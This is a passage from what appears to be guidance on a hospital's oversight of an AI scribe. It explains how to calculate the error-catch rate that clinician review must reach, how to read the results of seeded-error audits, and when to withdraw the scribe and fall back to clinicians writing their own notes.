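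- **The withdrawal point.** The result at which the hospital will stop counting human review as a safeguard, and what it will do then.

The hospital can calculate that last item by using the residual error rate it will accept as r in the paired audit's formula, H = 1 − r/p. If it accepts serious errors in no more than 2% of signed notes and 5% of drafts have one, clinicians must catch at least 60%. The quarterly seeded test has a margin of about ten points, so clinicians would need to catch roughly 70% of the seeded errors for the hospital to be reasonably confident of meeting its limit. At 65% the result is inconclusive, and the hospital would need a larger test. At 45% review has clearly failed, at least for the kinds of error in the test.

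Once review fails, the hospital should treat the drafts as if nobody had checked them. The drafts' 5% error rate is well above the 2% limit, so the hospital would have to stop using the scribe for the affected sections until it or the supplier fixed the problem. AESIA advises that people should be able to switch a system off immediately and have a plan for continuing the work it was doing. Here, that means leaving enough time in the schedule for clinicians to write their own notes. The hospital should set the limit before it sees any results, and name someone with the authority to enforce it even if the scribe is popular.
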